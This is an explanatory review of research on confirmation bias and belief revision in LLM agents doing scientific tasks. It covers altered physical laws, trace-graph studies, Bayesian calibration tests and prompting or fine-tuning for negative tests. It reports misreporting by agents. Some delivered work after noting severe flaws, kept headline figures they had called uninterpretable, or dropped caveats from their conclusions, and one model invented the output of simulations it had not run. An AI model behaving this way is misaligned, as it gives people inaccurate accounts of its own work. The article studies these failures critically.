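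*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 20 classic laws and altered versions of them. Given four observations, GPT-6 Astra stated the exact classic law in 67% of runs. Neither it nor any of the other eight models ever stated an altered law exactly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the classic laws kept the models from accepting the altered ones. That may be part of the reason, but the alterations can also make the formulas more complicated, and four observations provide little evidence. Altering laws from papers published in 2026, which the models were unlikely to know, also cut GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 21% to 10%.

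The strongest models had little trouble when the task gave them both the classic and altered versions of a law and they only had to work out which applied. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 82% of runs with the classic version and 88% with the altered one, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 98% and 97%. Weaker models still favoured the familiar law. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, for example, succeeded in 92% of runs with the classic version but only 48% with the altered one. The best models therefore seem to struggle mostly with coming up with the unfamiliar formula.

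Settling on a law early can also affect which experiments an agent runs. In *DiscoverPhysics*, by Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), agents release particles in 22 invented worlds and watch how they move. Experiments beyond the fourth round did not significantly improve GPT-5.5's explanations, though its predictions kept getting more accurate. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to choose a law early and then adjust its numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 made better use of extra rounds and solved 50% of the worlds within five attempts, compared with 36% for GPT-5.5. In one failed run, the agent measured at too few points in time to discover that the force was changing, and an agent that assumes a constant force has little reason to measure at more.

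The prompt in those experiments warned agents that the laws might differ from our own. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes a harder test, in which models explored altered worlds without a research task or any hints about the laws. Only one of the twelve models discovered any laws.

### When keeping a familiar law is reasonable

An agent that keeps a familiar law despite some contrary evidence isn't necessarily biased. Familiar laws are usually right, and Chauhan calls this kind of prior knowledge useful for narrowing the search. Bayes' rule shows how much evidence should be needed to overcome it:

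log [P(variant | data) / P(familiar | data)] = log [P(data | variant) / P(data | familiar)] + log [P(variant) / P(familiar)].

The terms on the right are the logs of the likelihood ratio and the prior odds.

Suppose an agent is studying drag in an ordinary laboratory and has good grounds for odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the linear law over a variant. Its data are 50 times more probable under the variant. This reduces the odds to 20 to 1 in favour of the linear law, or about 95%, so keeping the law is reasonable. A second, independent data set of the same strength shifts the odds by another factor of 50, which makes the variant 2.5 times as likely as the linear law. An agent that is still 95% confident in the linear law is now giving the evidence too little weight.

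The right prior also depends on the setting. If the agent knows that half of its tasks use altered laws, the prior odds are even, and the first data set alone makes the variant 98% likely.

An agent with a strong prior and an agent with confirmation bias can write the same report after one experiment. But the agent with the strong prior changes its odds by the full likelihood ratio, whichever hypothesis the result favours. The biased agent gives unwelcome results less weight than welcome ones, or avoids tests that could produce them. Studies of belief updating record an agent's confidence before and after each result, which can help tell the two apart.

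By this standard, the drag case is unclear. Chauhan reports neither the likelihood ratio nor the agent's confidence, and a simple law that predicts well is a defensible choice. The agent should still have reported the exponent of 1.54, because the difference matters outside the range of the data. If the two laws agree at one speed, the variant gives about four times as much drag at ten times that speed.

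Some of the Blicket errors are easier to judge because even a very strong prior in favour of "any" rules could not justify them. In these cases, GPT-4o chose an "any" rule when answering from a complete record of an "all" game, although that record had already refuted every "any" rule.

A hypothesis that the agent has never considered effectively has a prior of zero, and no likelihood ratio can raise it. The agent may realise that something is missing if every hypothesis on its list predicts badly, but DeepSeek-R1 had no such warning, because "only object 7" predicted everything in its record. It could have found the mistake without thinking of "all" rules, by taking off each of the other six objects in turn and checking whether the light stayed on.

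## Whether results change what the agent believes

A result that contradicts a hypothesis helps only if the agent changes the hypothesis. In one run, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out the structure of an unknown molecule from its spectra. It suspected an isopropyl ester and simulated that molecule's spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed one from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but it still submitted the isopropyl ester in its final message, on the grounds that simulations can have errors.

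This was a poor excuse, because an isopropyl group has two identical CH₃ groups, so the six hydrogens follow from the structure however rough the simulation is. The agent had chosen a good test and read the result correctly, but it didn't revise its answer.

The run is one of more than 25,000 agent runs that Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They conclude that agents can carry out scientific procedures but mostly don't reason scientifically. The data support part of that conclusion, but the headline percentages are easy to misread.

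### Eight domains, three models, two scaffolds

The tasks come from eight scientific domains. Four mainly require the agent to carry out a procedure correctly: simulating molecules, building models of surfaces that molecules stick to, training a program to predict the properties of materials, and operating an atomic force microscope. Three require hypotheses about something hidden, because the agent has to determine a molecule's structure from spectra, identify the ions in a solution, or work out a network of resistors from measurements between pairs of points. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, falls in between.

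Ríos-García and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss 120B, each in two simple scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as one stream of text, while in structured tool calling it requests tools through a fixed format. The scaffolds are otherwise alike, with a limit of 20 to 40 model calls per task.

Scores were much lower on the hypothesis-driven tasks. With ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% on building surfaces, but its score on identifying ions fell from 60% to 28% as the number of possible ions grew. GPT-4o scored 6% and 0% on the same ion tasks.

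### Turning a trace into a graph

To study how agents handled evidence, the researchers converted a sample of ReAct traces into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling in two passes. In the first, it marked the steps of each trace, using these main labels:

- **hypothesis**: a candidate explanation that the agent could revise
- **test**: an action that seeks new information
- **evidence**: what the tool returned
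- **judgement**: an interpretation that goes beyond the raw output
- **commitment**: a sign that the agent has settled on an answer that the evidence doesn't yet fully support

In the second pass, it drew arrows between steps, with labels such as "tests", "contradicts" and "updates to". An update is an arrow from a hypothesis to a revised version of it.

In the ideal graph for the agent with the broken classifier, the hypothesis "the new schedule causes the drop" leads to a test, a run with the old schedule. The test leads to evidence, a score of 84%, and the evidence leads to a judgement, "the old schedule drops too". That judgement contradicts the hypothesis, which the agent revises to "the new data cause the drop". Most of the failures that Ríos-García and colleagues count are missing arrows. If no arrow leads from the 84%, the agent never used the result. If no arrow leads from one hypothesis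 to a revised one, the agent never updated its beliefs.

The table gives the share of traces in which each pattern appeared. The columns for single models are averages across domains.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A result that the agent never used | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A hypothesis that the agent never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
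| No revision of any hypothesis | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| A revision prompted by contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

Unused results appeared in 82% of traces from the procedural tasks, 66% from synthesis planning and 60% from the hypothesis-driven tasks. Untested hypotheses were more common than average in the hypothesis-driven tasks, at 63%.

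### What the percentages count

The 68% in the first row is the share of traces with at least one unused result, not the share of all results that agents ignored. If a trace has 20 results and each has a 5.5% chance of going unused, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unused result is 1 − 0.945²⁰, or about 68%.

The labelling rules probably raise this figure further, because they count everything a tool returns as evidence, even a message that a file was saved. That would help explain why the rate is highest in the procedural tasks. It may also explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to make the most tool calls, did worse on this measure than the much less successful gpt-oss 120B.

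Some of the results that count as unused did matter. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved a list of 20 molecules with the right chemical formula, including the correct answer. It mentioned the list twice, but then simulated a molecule with two carbon atoms too few, which can't have been on the list, and went on to make other guesses of its own.

The 71% and 26% rates are largely the same finding. If 71% of traces contain no revision, the other 29% contain at least one, and 26% contain one prompted by contrary evidence. So when these agents revised a hypothesis, contrary evidence was nearly always the reason.

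Both rates also include agents that never met a contrary result and therefore had nothing to revise. An agent that guesses the right circuit at the start should keep its guess. A fairer measure would cover only traces in which something contradicted a hypothesis. Ríos-García and colleagues don't report that measure, but their figures for each model allow a rough estimate. An unresolved contradiction appeared in 23% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traces, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of gpt-oss 120B's. Among Claude's traces that contain either an unresolved contradiction or a revision prompted by evidence, the share with a revision is at least

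41 / (41 + 23) = 64%.

The figure is a lower bound because some traces may contain both. The same sum gives 47% for GPT-4o and 62% for gpt-oss 120B. These agents still left many contradictions unresolved, but they responded to contrary evidence much more often than the 26% figure suggests. Chauhan's altered physical laws would suit this kind of measurement better because they are designed to make the familiar answer wrong.

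An agent can also think of many explanations without revising any. In a molecular simulation, GPT-4o mistook a folder for the file that describes the forces between atoms. When the simulation kept failing, GPT-4o blamed the heating rate, among other things. The trace contains six hypotheses, but GPT-4o never revisited the one about the folder.

### How far to trust the labels

Three experts reviewed the model's labels on 25 of the 626 traces. They agreed with the model on 95.7% of labels and with one another on 92.6%. They seem to have marked each label and arrow as correct or incorrect. Two people who each marked 95.7% of labels as correct at random would agree 0.957² + 0.043² = 91.8% of the time. This is why Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.067.

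Ríos-García and colleagues reply that kappa is misleading when one answer is so common, and they report an adjusted version of 0.853. Their reply is partly reasonable, since the experts found few wrong labels. But approving the arrows on a graph is a weak check for missing ones, and missing arrows define most of the failures. The labelling model also had instructions to leave out an arrow whenever it was uncertain, so its mistakes probably make agents look less responsive to evidence than they were.

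A model may also use a result without writing in its trace that it did. For example, if an agent drops a candidate after seeing a spectrum but doesn't record the decision, the trace contains nothing to label. One way to check would be to change a single result, replay the run from that point and see whether the agent's next step changes.

The published rates aren't fully consistent either. The opening of the paper's appendix on reasoning reports revision after refutation in 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traces and 1% of GPT-4o's, but the table it cites gives 41% and 21%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

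Better evidence comes from 773 traces of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o that experts labelled by hand. The experts marked 1,465 steps at which an agent repeated tool calls without using new information, and 176 at which it recognised a dead end and changed its approach. With ReAct, the ratio was about 14 to 1 for GPT-4o and 3 to 1 for Claude. Only one expert labelled each trace, so there is no measure of agreement between experts. Still, these counts don't depend on missing arrows. They support the finding that agents often carry on regardless of what they have just learned, and suggest that the stronger model does so less.

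### How much depends on the base model

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute these failures to base models and argue that better scaffolds alone can't fix them. Their main figures come from a statistical model that predicts how often an agent succeeds. Its inputs include the task's domain and difficulty, the scaffold, the length of the tool descriptions, and the base model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain. They estimated knowledge and reasoning ability from separate sets of questions.

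In the abstract, the base model accounts for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%. In the body of the paper, the 41.4% is the share for reasoning ability alone, and the combination of domain and difficulty accounts for another 30.1%. An appendix gives the base model a combined share of 45.2% for knowledge and reasoning.

Explained variance is the part of the differences in success rates that the statistical model can account for, so the 41.4% doesn't measure the share of failures or how often agents revise their beliefs. The figure also depends on what the researchers chose to compare. The three base models differed greatly in ability, while the two scaffolds did nearly the same thing.

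Averaging hides some very large differences, even between these two scaffolds. On building surfaces, gpt-oss 120B scored 0% with ReAct and 100% with structured tool calling. On predicting material properties, it scored 0% and 80%, respectively. Badly formatted output is a likely reason, since it affected 41% of gpt-oss 120B's traces. The statistical model can't represent a scaffold effect that varies by base model, because it uses the same effect for all of them.

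The graphs all come from the ReAct scaffold, so they can't show whether the scaffold affects belief revision. The hand-labelled traces cover both scaffolds, and in them most kinds of behaviour differed more between the two models than between the scaffolds. But neither scaffold required an agent to respond to a contrary result, so the study can't rule out that such a requirement would help.

Another experiment tested whether agents could recover from mistakes made in earlier runs. The researchers started new runs with steps copied from earlier ones, using tasks the agent had sometimes solved and sometimes failed. When an agent inherited nearly all the steps of a failed run on spectra or ions, its success rate fell to 12% or less. On predicting material properties, it stayed at 40% or more. Ríos-García and colleagues suggest that the earlier reasoning anchored the agent to a wrong idea. That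 may be right, but on the ion tasks the agent may also have had too little chemical solution left to find the answer, because the supply is limited and replaying a failed run repeats its experiments.

### How people handle refuting results

No people did these tasks, so the study can't show whether scientists would revise their hypotheses more often than the agents. Older research suggests that this depends on how clear the contrary result is and how hard the problem is.

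In a 1977 study, *Confirmation Bias in a Simulated Research Environment*, Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney asked people to discover the laws of a small artificial world on a computer screen. After forming a hypothesis, people mostly chose settings that would probably confirm it over settings where they could test alternatives. But when they got a result that clearly refuted the hypothesis, they generally gave up the hypothesis.

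In 1978, the same psychologists ran a follow-up study using a much more complicated world. Participants often kept a hypothesis after a result contradicted it, or dropped it and later came back to it. This can be reasonable in a complicated world, where a hypothesis can be wrong in one detail and still be the best available starting point. A person who abandons every idea at its first failure may never develop one far enough to be useful.

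Working scientists don't abandon a hypothesis at its first failure either. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent long periods in molecular biology laboratories during the 1990s, recording meetings and following projects. More than half of the results he and his colleagues analysed were unexpected. The scientists usually blamed the method first, and became much more willing to change their theory when the surprising result recurred. At the meetings, scientists also proposed explanations that the colleague who ran the experiment had not considered.

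By this standard, the agent with the isopropyl ester was entitled to suspect its simulation. Its mistake was to submit its answer without testing that suspicion. It could have simulated a molecule whose spectrum it already knew and checked whether the program miscounted hydrogens. Scientists who blame the method normally have to repeat the experiment or fix the method, which is how they eventually come to accept a result that keeps recurring.

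### Agents that find a flaw and keep the conclusion

Newer models make a similar mistake in longer projects. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, built 100 research tasks from published papers. Each task describes what scientists knew before the paper and what remained unexplained, but leaves out the paper's findings. The agent plans a study, searches the literature, runs experiments, writes a report and reviews it. Eight combinations of model and scaffold, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, each attempted every task once, for a total of 800 runs.

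Fei and colleagues sort failures into 45 categories. Their confirmation-bias category covers agents that concentrate on favourable data and ignore failed checks and counterevidence. It applied clearly to 258 runs (32%) and with qualifications to another 162. Two related categories were more common. In 61% of runs, the agent acknowledged contrary evidence during its analysis but ignored it in its conclusions. In 82.5%, the agent found a severe flaw when reviewing its work but delivered the work without fixing it.

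The study's example of confirmation bias came from DeepSeek-V4 Pro, which tested whether models could recognise slipping in synthetic data that it had generated. Its main finding was that the hypothesis was refuted, because no model exceeded 85% accuracy. It acknowledged in its discussion that the synthetic data could plausibly be harder than real data, which would make the models look worse than they are, but dismissed this objection with three arguments that didn't address the difficulty of the data. It already had evidence that the objection was right, because accuracy had reached 100% in an earlier version with much larger slips.

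This agent protected its conclusion that the hypothesis was false. The number of hypotheses an agent refutes is therefore a poor measure of its open-mindedness, because it can become as attached to a refutation as to a confirmation. A better measure is how it treats evidence against whatever it currently believes.

Another agent compared simple forecasting models with a neural network at predicting the energy that buildings use for heating and cooling. It reported that a simple model's error was 22.4% lower than the network's. But the network had barely learned anything. It explained under 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent noted that more than 60% was typical. The agent called the headline result "uninterpretable" in its review, but the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure. Retraining the network would have shown whether the simple model was any good.

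Claude Opus 4.8 did much the same in a chemistry simulation. It reported an energy difference of about 2 kilocalories per mole, compared with exactly zero in a control. It noted in its review that the control had to come out at zero because of how the simulation chose its samples, but it left this out when it presented the contrast in its conclusion.

In cases like these, the agent has already done the difficult part by finding the problem, which appears in the review section. Telling it to look harder for contrary evidence would probably not have helped, because nothing required it to change its conclusion once it had the evidence.

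The rates call for caution because Claude Opus 5, the model that judged the runs, was told to describe 25 to 40 separate problems in each. Software rejected reports with too few problems and prompted the model for more. The average run was marked with about 16 of the 45 failure types. The instructions also singled out flaws that an agent names but doesn't correct, which may help explain why that category ranked first.

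The judge agreed fairly well with experts on a sample of 50 runs (a kappa of 0.75 for individual failure types). However, the experts used the same rubric, so the comparison doesn't show whether the rubric leads graders to find too many faults. Fei and colleagues also don't report agreement on confirmation bias separately. The 32% figure is therefore more useful as evidence that the problem is widespread than as an estimate of how often it affects a conclusion.

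### Learning more from good news than bad

A trace can show whether an agent revised its belief, but usually not whether it did so by the right amount. Researchers need to measure the belief before and after each result to judge the amount.

An early attempt was *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, by Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024). They had language models choose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards, as in psychology experiments on people. The models learned more from outcomes that were better than expected than from outcomes that were worse. A simple way to write this is

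new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate),

where the learning rate α is larger after a pleasant surprise than after an unpleasant one. Take an option that pays 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, and suppose α is 0.3 after good news and 0.1 after bad. The estimate settles around 0.75 instead of 0.5, because that is where the average rise (0.3 × 0.25) equals the average fall (0.1 × 0.75). More experience doesn't correct the error.

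This could be plain optimism, but two other results point to something closer to confirmation bias. When models also saw the reward they would have got from the option they didn't choose, the pattern reversed for that option, and they learned more from bad news than from good. Both tendencies make the model's own choice look better. When the task didn't present the model as making the choice, the asymmetry disappeared.

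The models in that study are several generations old, and they were estimating rewards rather than testing explanations. Schubert and colleagues also trained idealised agents to do well at such tasks and found similar patterns in them, so the asymmetry may be partly a good adaptation to the task. A test of biased updating should still include the model's own choices or hypotheses, since the bias may not appear without them.

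### Comparing models' beliefs with exact answers

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) made a stricter comparison in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They asked models for their probabilities after each experiment and compared these with the *posterior*, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives from the evidence.

The main test, ProteinWorld, uses invented proteins so that models can't rely on what they remember. Each protein belongs to one of eight classes, and the model can choose among six experiments. The prompt gives the starting probability of each class and the exact rules by which classes produce results, so there is a correct posterior after every result. The second test is Twenty Questions with animals, in which the model itself estimates how likely each answer would be for each animal. Comparing those estimates with the model's overall beliefs shows whether the two are consistent.

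Filbry and colleagues measure the gap with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If p is the exact probability of each hypothesis and q is the model's, the divergence is

sum over hypotheses of p × log (p / q).

The divergence is zero when the model's probabilities match the exact ones, and it is largest when the model all but rules out a hypothesis that is still plausible. If the exact probabilities of two hypotheses are 80% and 20% and the model gives 98% and 2%, the divergence is 0.43 bits. If the exact probabilities are 98% and 2% and the model is too cautious, giving 80% and 20%, the divergence is only 0.22 bits.

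Without written reasoning, each of the five models in the main comparison ended up giving the right answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than a program that used Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments. The five included Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-35B as well as older models. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. The weaker ones did no better than guessing.

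Reasoning removed most of the gap. In the simpler version of ProteinWorld, the divergence of the newer models fell close to zero, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program at finding the right class. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. In Twenty Questions, Gemma's beliefs stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers.

A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the posterior, so the model has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without a hint. When it couldn't run code, it sometimes made up the output of a simulation it hadn't run, and sometimes used approximations that were too crude. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program. Inventing results is a worse problem than updating slowly, because the agent then revises its beliefs on evidence that doesn't exist.

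Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models' probabilities for related events were consistent. If a model gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative, the total is 110%, and someone could construct a set of bets that the model is certain to lose. When the researchers asked about related events in separate conversations, more than half of the cases were inconsistent for almost every model and type of check. Within a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. An agent that splits a project across several conversations may therefore need a written record of its beliefs to keep them consistent.

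These results make it unlikely that agents ignore contrary evidence because they can't do the calculation. The agent with the isopropyl ester needed no calculation, and it had already stated the right conclusion. But ProteinWorld supplies a complete list of hypotheses, their starting probabilities and the chance of each result under each hypothesis, which are usually the hardest things to work out in research. It also requires new probabilities after every result, which ordinary research tasks rarely do.

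ProteinWorld also provides little evidence about confirmation bias, because the model did not propose any of the hypotheses and the divergence doesn't show the direction of an error. A more direct test would give a model equally strong results for and against an explanation it proposed. A result that is four times as likely under the model's hypothesis as under a rival should raise its belief in the hypothesis from 50% to 80%, and an equally strong result for the rival should lower it from 50% to 20%. A model that moves to 80% in the first case but only to 35% in the second is biased, even if it records both results correctly. Repeating the test with someone else's explanation would show whether the bias depends on who proposed it. Research protocols that make agents record their beliefs before each experiment would provide the same numbers for real projects.

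## Prompts and training that change the choice of tests

The simplest way to get more negative tests is to ask for them. Tweney, Doherty and colleagues (1980) tried this on people with Wason's 2-4-6 puzzle. They easily got people to look for contrary evidence, but this didn't make people any more efficient at finding the rule. Waiting to introduce the idea until people had a firm hypothesis didn't help either, and teaching people to consider several hypotheses at each step made them worse at the task. Asking people to find two rules instead of one helped dramatically.

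### Why two rules are easier to find than one

This is the *Dual-Goal* version mentioned earlier, in which triples that fit the hidden rule are labelled DAX and all others MED. The puzzle is logically the same as the ordinary one, because anyone who knows one rule also knows the other. Yet Gale and Ball (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2–4–6 task*, put success at about 20% for the ordinary puzzle and over 60% for this one.

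One explanation is that a positive test of the MED guess can refute the DAX guess. Someone who thinks DAX means "increasing by two" may take MED to mean "increasing by unequal steps" and test 1-2-4. The answer "DAX" refutes both guesses. Another explanation is that "MED" sounds less like a failure than "no". Gale and Ball tested the second explanation by replacing "DAX" and "MED" with "fits" and "does not fit", and participants still did better with two rules. They also noticed that successful participants had nearly always tried at least one descending triple.

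Gale and Ball (2005), in *Contrast-Class Cues and Dual Goal Facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, asked people to find two rules, DAX and MED, and gave them an example of each at the start. The DAX example was always 2-4-6. When the MED example was 6-4-2, 17 of 23 people (74%) found the DAX rule. When it was 4-4-4, 4 of 20 did (20%), and in a follow-up with 9-8-1, 8 of 22 did (36%). Everyone had two rules to find and tried exactly ten triples, so neither the second rule nor extra tests can explain the difference. In the first two groups, everyone who found the DAX rule had tried a descending triple. People who succeeded were told "MED" about as often as those who failed, and their triples were about equally varied.

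The example 6-4-2 probably works so well because it differs from 2-4-6 only in the order of its numbers, which nearly gives away the rule. But the result also shows how a negative test can help without refuting a hypothesis. The hypothesis "increasing by two" correctly predicts that 6-4-2 won't fit, but the test may still bring "ascending" to mind for someone who hasn't considered it.

*Think-in-Opposites* training encourages such tests directly. Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, taught 60 people to name a property of the starting triple, write down its opposite and use the opposite to make a new triple. Of these people, 78% found the rule within three announcements, compared with 37% of people who had no training and 38% of a third group, who only listed properties and made triples from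 them. A 2023 study had also found a benefit, but it compared the training only with no training, so listing properties might have been enough to produce that benefit.

People trained to use opposites tried fewer triples before each announcement than untrained people, but they were more likely to try a descending triple and tried it earlier. Their advantage therefore came from their choice of triples rather than from running more tests.

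### The two methods as prompts

Jhaveri and colleagues turned both methods into prompts for their number game. With the Dual-Goal prompt, the model states a DAX rule and a MED rule before each test. With Think-in-Opposites, it picks one feature of the example, proposes a triple that is opposite in that feature, and tests whether it still fits. For instance, a model that starts from 97-67-37 might notice that the numbers decrease and try 37-67-97. If the answer is "yes", the order probably doesn't matter.

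The table shows their average results for the six models in thinking mode and the five without it. The share of negative tests is the average of the shares calculated from each model's I:C ratio.

| Models | Prompt | Games solved | Negative tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Plain | 42% | 22% |
| Thinking | Dual-Goal | 57% | 39% |
| Thinking | Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 31% |
| Without thinking | Plain | 19% | 30% |
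| Without thinking | Dual-Goal | 13% | 31% |
| Without thinking | Think-in-Opposites | 25% | 31% |

The paper's abstract gives a rise in success from 42% to 56%, averaged over the two prompts for the thinking models only. Across all eleven models, the same average rises from 32% to 39%.

Dual-Goal caused a statistically significant drop in the average performance of the models without thinking. The drop came almost entirely from two models. Qwen3-14B fell from 18 solved games to 10, and Qwen3-32B from 26 to 8. All eight of Qwen3-32B's wins were correct first guesses, so it found no rules by testing. This is probably because these models write only a few words per turn. If a model states the MED rule by putting "not" in front of its DAX rule, it writes a second sentence without gaining a new idea to test.

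For thinking models, the effect of Dual-Goal depended heavily on the type of rule. On rules about signs, such as "all positive", Dual-Goal raised their average success from 14% to 72%, while Think-in-Opposites raised it only to 26%. On rules about number properties, such as "all prime", Dual-Goal lowered success from 65% to 57%. This breakdown leaves out 23 of the 203 games that thinking models solved with the plain prompt, too few to explain the rise on sign rules. Guesses about sign rules are more likely to be too narrow, so Dual-Goal helped most where the theory predicts that negative tests should.

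All of these models are old as of December 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest, solved 58 of 80 games with the plain prompt and 62 with each of the other two prompts, so today's models may have less to gain.

### Do more negative tests cause the gains?

The results for sign rules suggest that negative tests can matter a great deal, but they don't show that the prompts work mainly by increasing the number of negative tests. The models without thinking ran almost the same share of negative tests with all three prompts, yet their success fell with one prompt and rose with another.

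The thinking model QwQ-32B, for example, solved 40 games with the plain prompt and 47 with Think-in-Opposites, though its I:C ratio barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37. Dual-Goal raised the ratio to 0.81, but the model still solved only 46 games. If the improvement depended on the number of negative tests, Dual-Goal should have helped much more than Think-in-Opposites.

This case warrants caution for two reasons. The difference of seven games out of 80 could be chance. Also, the ratio was steady only in the total, where most tests come from unsolved games. The share of negative tests rose from 40% to 48% in solved games and fell from 24% to 21% in unsolved ones. But the two sets of solved games aren't the same, so this doesn't show that extra negative tests caused the additional games to be solved.

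Better evidence comes from the version in which Jhaveri and colleagues gave models a list of 12 equally likely rules and only four tests. Think-in-Opposites raised Qwen3-14B's share of negative tests from 47% to 66%, but its success rate stayed at 79%. For Qwen3-32B, the share rose from 50% to 67% and the success rate from 77% to 79%. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that this simpler task left less room for improvement, although the models still lost about a fifth of their games. When all the possible rules are listed, the most informative test is the one that splits the remaining rules most evenly, whether it is positive or negative.

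In newer models, too, looking for contrary evidence does not always go with getting the right answer. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions they answered by searching small collections of fictional documents. In exploratory trials, Xiao and Yu added instructions to seek counter-evidence or read both sides. In some cases agents opened counter-evidence more often but became less accurate, and in others accuracy improved with little change in what they opened.

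Their other results help explain why one instruction can't suit every model. When the user supplied a wrong hypothesis, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 percentage points, and the share of trials in which its searches returned any counter-evidence fell by 41 points. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell by 15 points, even though its searches returned counter-evidence as often as before. The wrong hypothesis had no detectable effect on Opus 5's accuracy. An instruction to search more widely might help GPT-5.6 Sol, but Haiku went wrong after searching, when it chose which results to open or decided what to believe.

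Negative tests seem to help when a guess is too narrow, and much of the remaining benefit seems to come from better tests and from thinking of better rules. The prompts can't separate these effects because they change several things at once. Think-in-Opposites, for example, also directly advises the model to run tests that contradict its current idea. Branchini and colleagues included a group that only listed properties, but Jhaveri and colleagues had no equivalent. A cleaner experiment would keep the prompt fixed and have software randomly choose, on each turn, whether the model must run a positive or a negative test.

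### Training a model to test as if it had the prompt

A prompt has to be there every time. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore tried to make the habit permanent by *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. They used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode:

1. A "teacher" model plays 1,600 games with the Think-in-Opposites prompt, using rules that don't appear in the final evaluation.
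2. Each game has 45 tests, which gives 72,000 examples. The researchers keep the turns on which the teacher proposes a test, along with its written reasoning, and leave out the turns on which it guesses the rule. They include failed games and tests that come after a correct guess.
3. The "student" model sees the same game history, but with the plain prompt in place of the teacher's.
4. Training adjusts the student to make the teacher's response more probable, one token at a time.

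The quantity that training minimises is

−sum over tokens of log P(teacher's next token | plain prompt, game so far, teacher's earlier tokens in this turn).

The student never sees the advice that shaped the teacher's tests, so it can predict those tests well only by adopting the same habits by default. The student can be the same model as the teacher or a smaller one. The table shows the results with the plain prompt.

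| Student | Games it learned to imitate | Games solved | Negative tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | its own, with Think-in-Opposites | 35% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B's, with the plain prompt | 44% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B's, with Think-in-Opposites | 59% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 41% | 12% |
| Qwen3-32B | its own, with Think-in-Opposites | 64% | 25% |

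Imitating itself clearly improved the larger model's success, while the smaller model's gain was just short of statistical significance. The third row gives the best evidence about cause. The 32B model ran very few negative tests with the plain prompt, yet training the 8B model to imitate it more than doubled the 8B model's success, with no significant change in the student's I:C ratio. The student must have learned something else, such as how to choose among possible tests or how to reason about earlier answers. The training examples include the teacher's reasoning, so this training affects more than the choice of tests.

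### From number triples to Blickets

Jhaveri and colleagues then gave the trained models the Blicket task, in which a player works out which objects turn on a machine. Their version also includes machines that need exactly one Blicket. Qwen3-32B had been trained only on number triples, but its success rate over 192 games rose from 57% to 77%, and its share of negative tests rose from 35% to 47%. This is good evidence that it learned more than tricks about numbers. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose only from 32% to 34%, which could easily be chance.

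An adapted Think-in-Opposites prompt on the untrained 32B model worked even better, at 86%. For models without thinking, the prompt again increased negative tests without increasing success. For Qwen3-32B without thinking, negative tests rose from 50% to 57%, while success fell from 64% to 56%.

### Does retrying a maths problem measure the same thing?

The last test of transfer used mathematics problems from AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard competition questions. After each wrong answer, the model was told it was wrong and tried again, up to five times, with its earlier attempts still in view. After all the retries, the original Qwen3-8B had solved 33% of the problems and the trained one 60%. The trained model solved ten problems that the original missed, and missed two that the original solved. On a second set, Beyond AIME, the 8B model's score rose from 30% to 40%. Qwen3-32B rose from 73% to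 80% on AIME 2025 and from 52% to 54% on Beyond AIME, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Jhaveri and colleagues compare repeating a wrong solution to confirmation bias. The comparison fits revising a belief after a contrary result, but not searching for evidence, because the model never chooses a test. Like Wason's participants, the model is also given a reliable verdict, which an unsupervised agent doesn't get.

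Retries also reward variety of any kind, because a problem counts as solved if any of the six attempts is right. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once if its attempts are independent (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47), but only a 10% chance if it repeats its first answer every time. Training that made answers less repetitive would therefore raise the score even if the model got no better at finding its mistakes.

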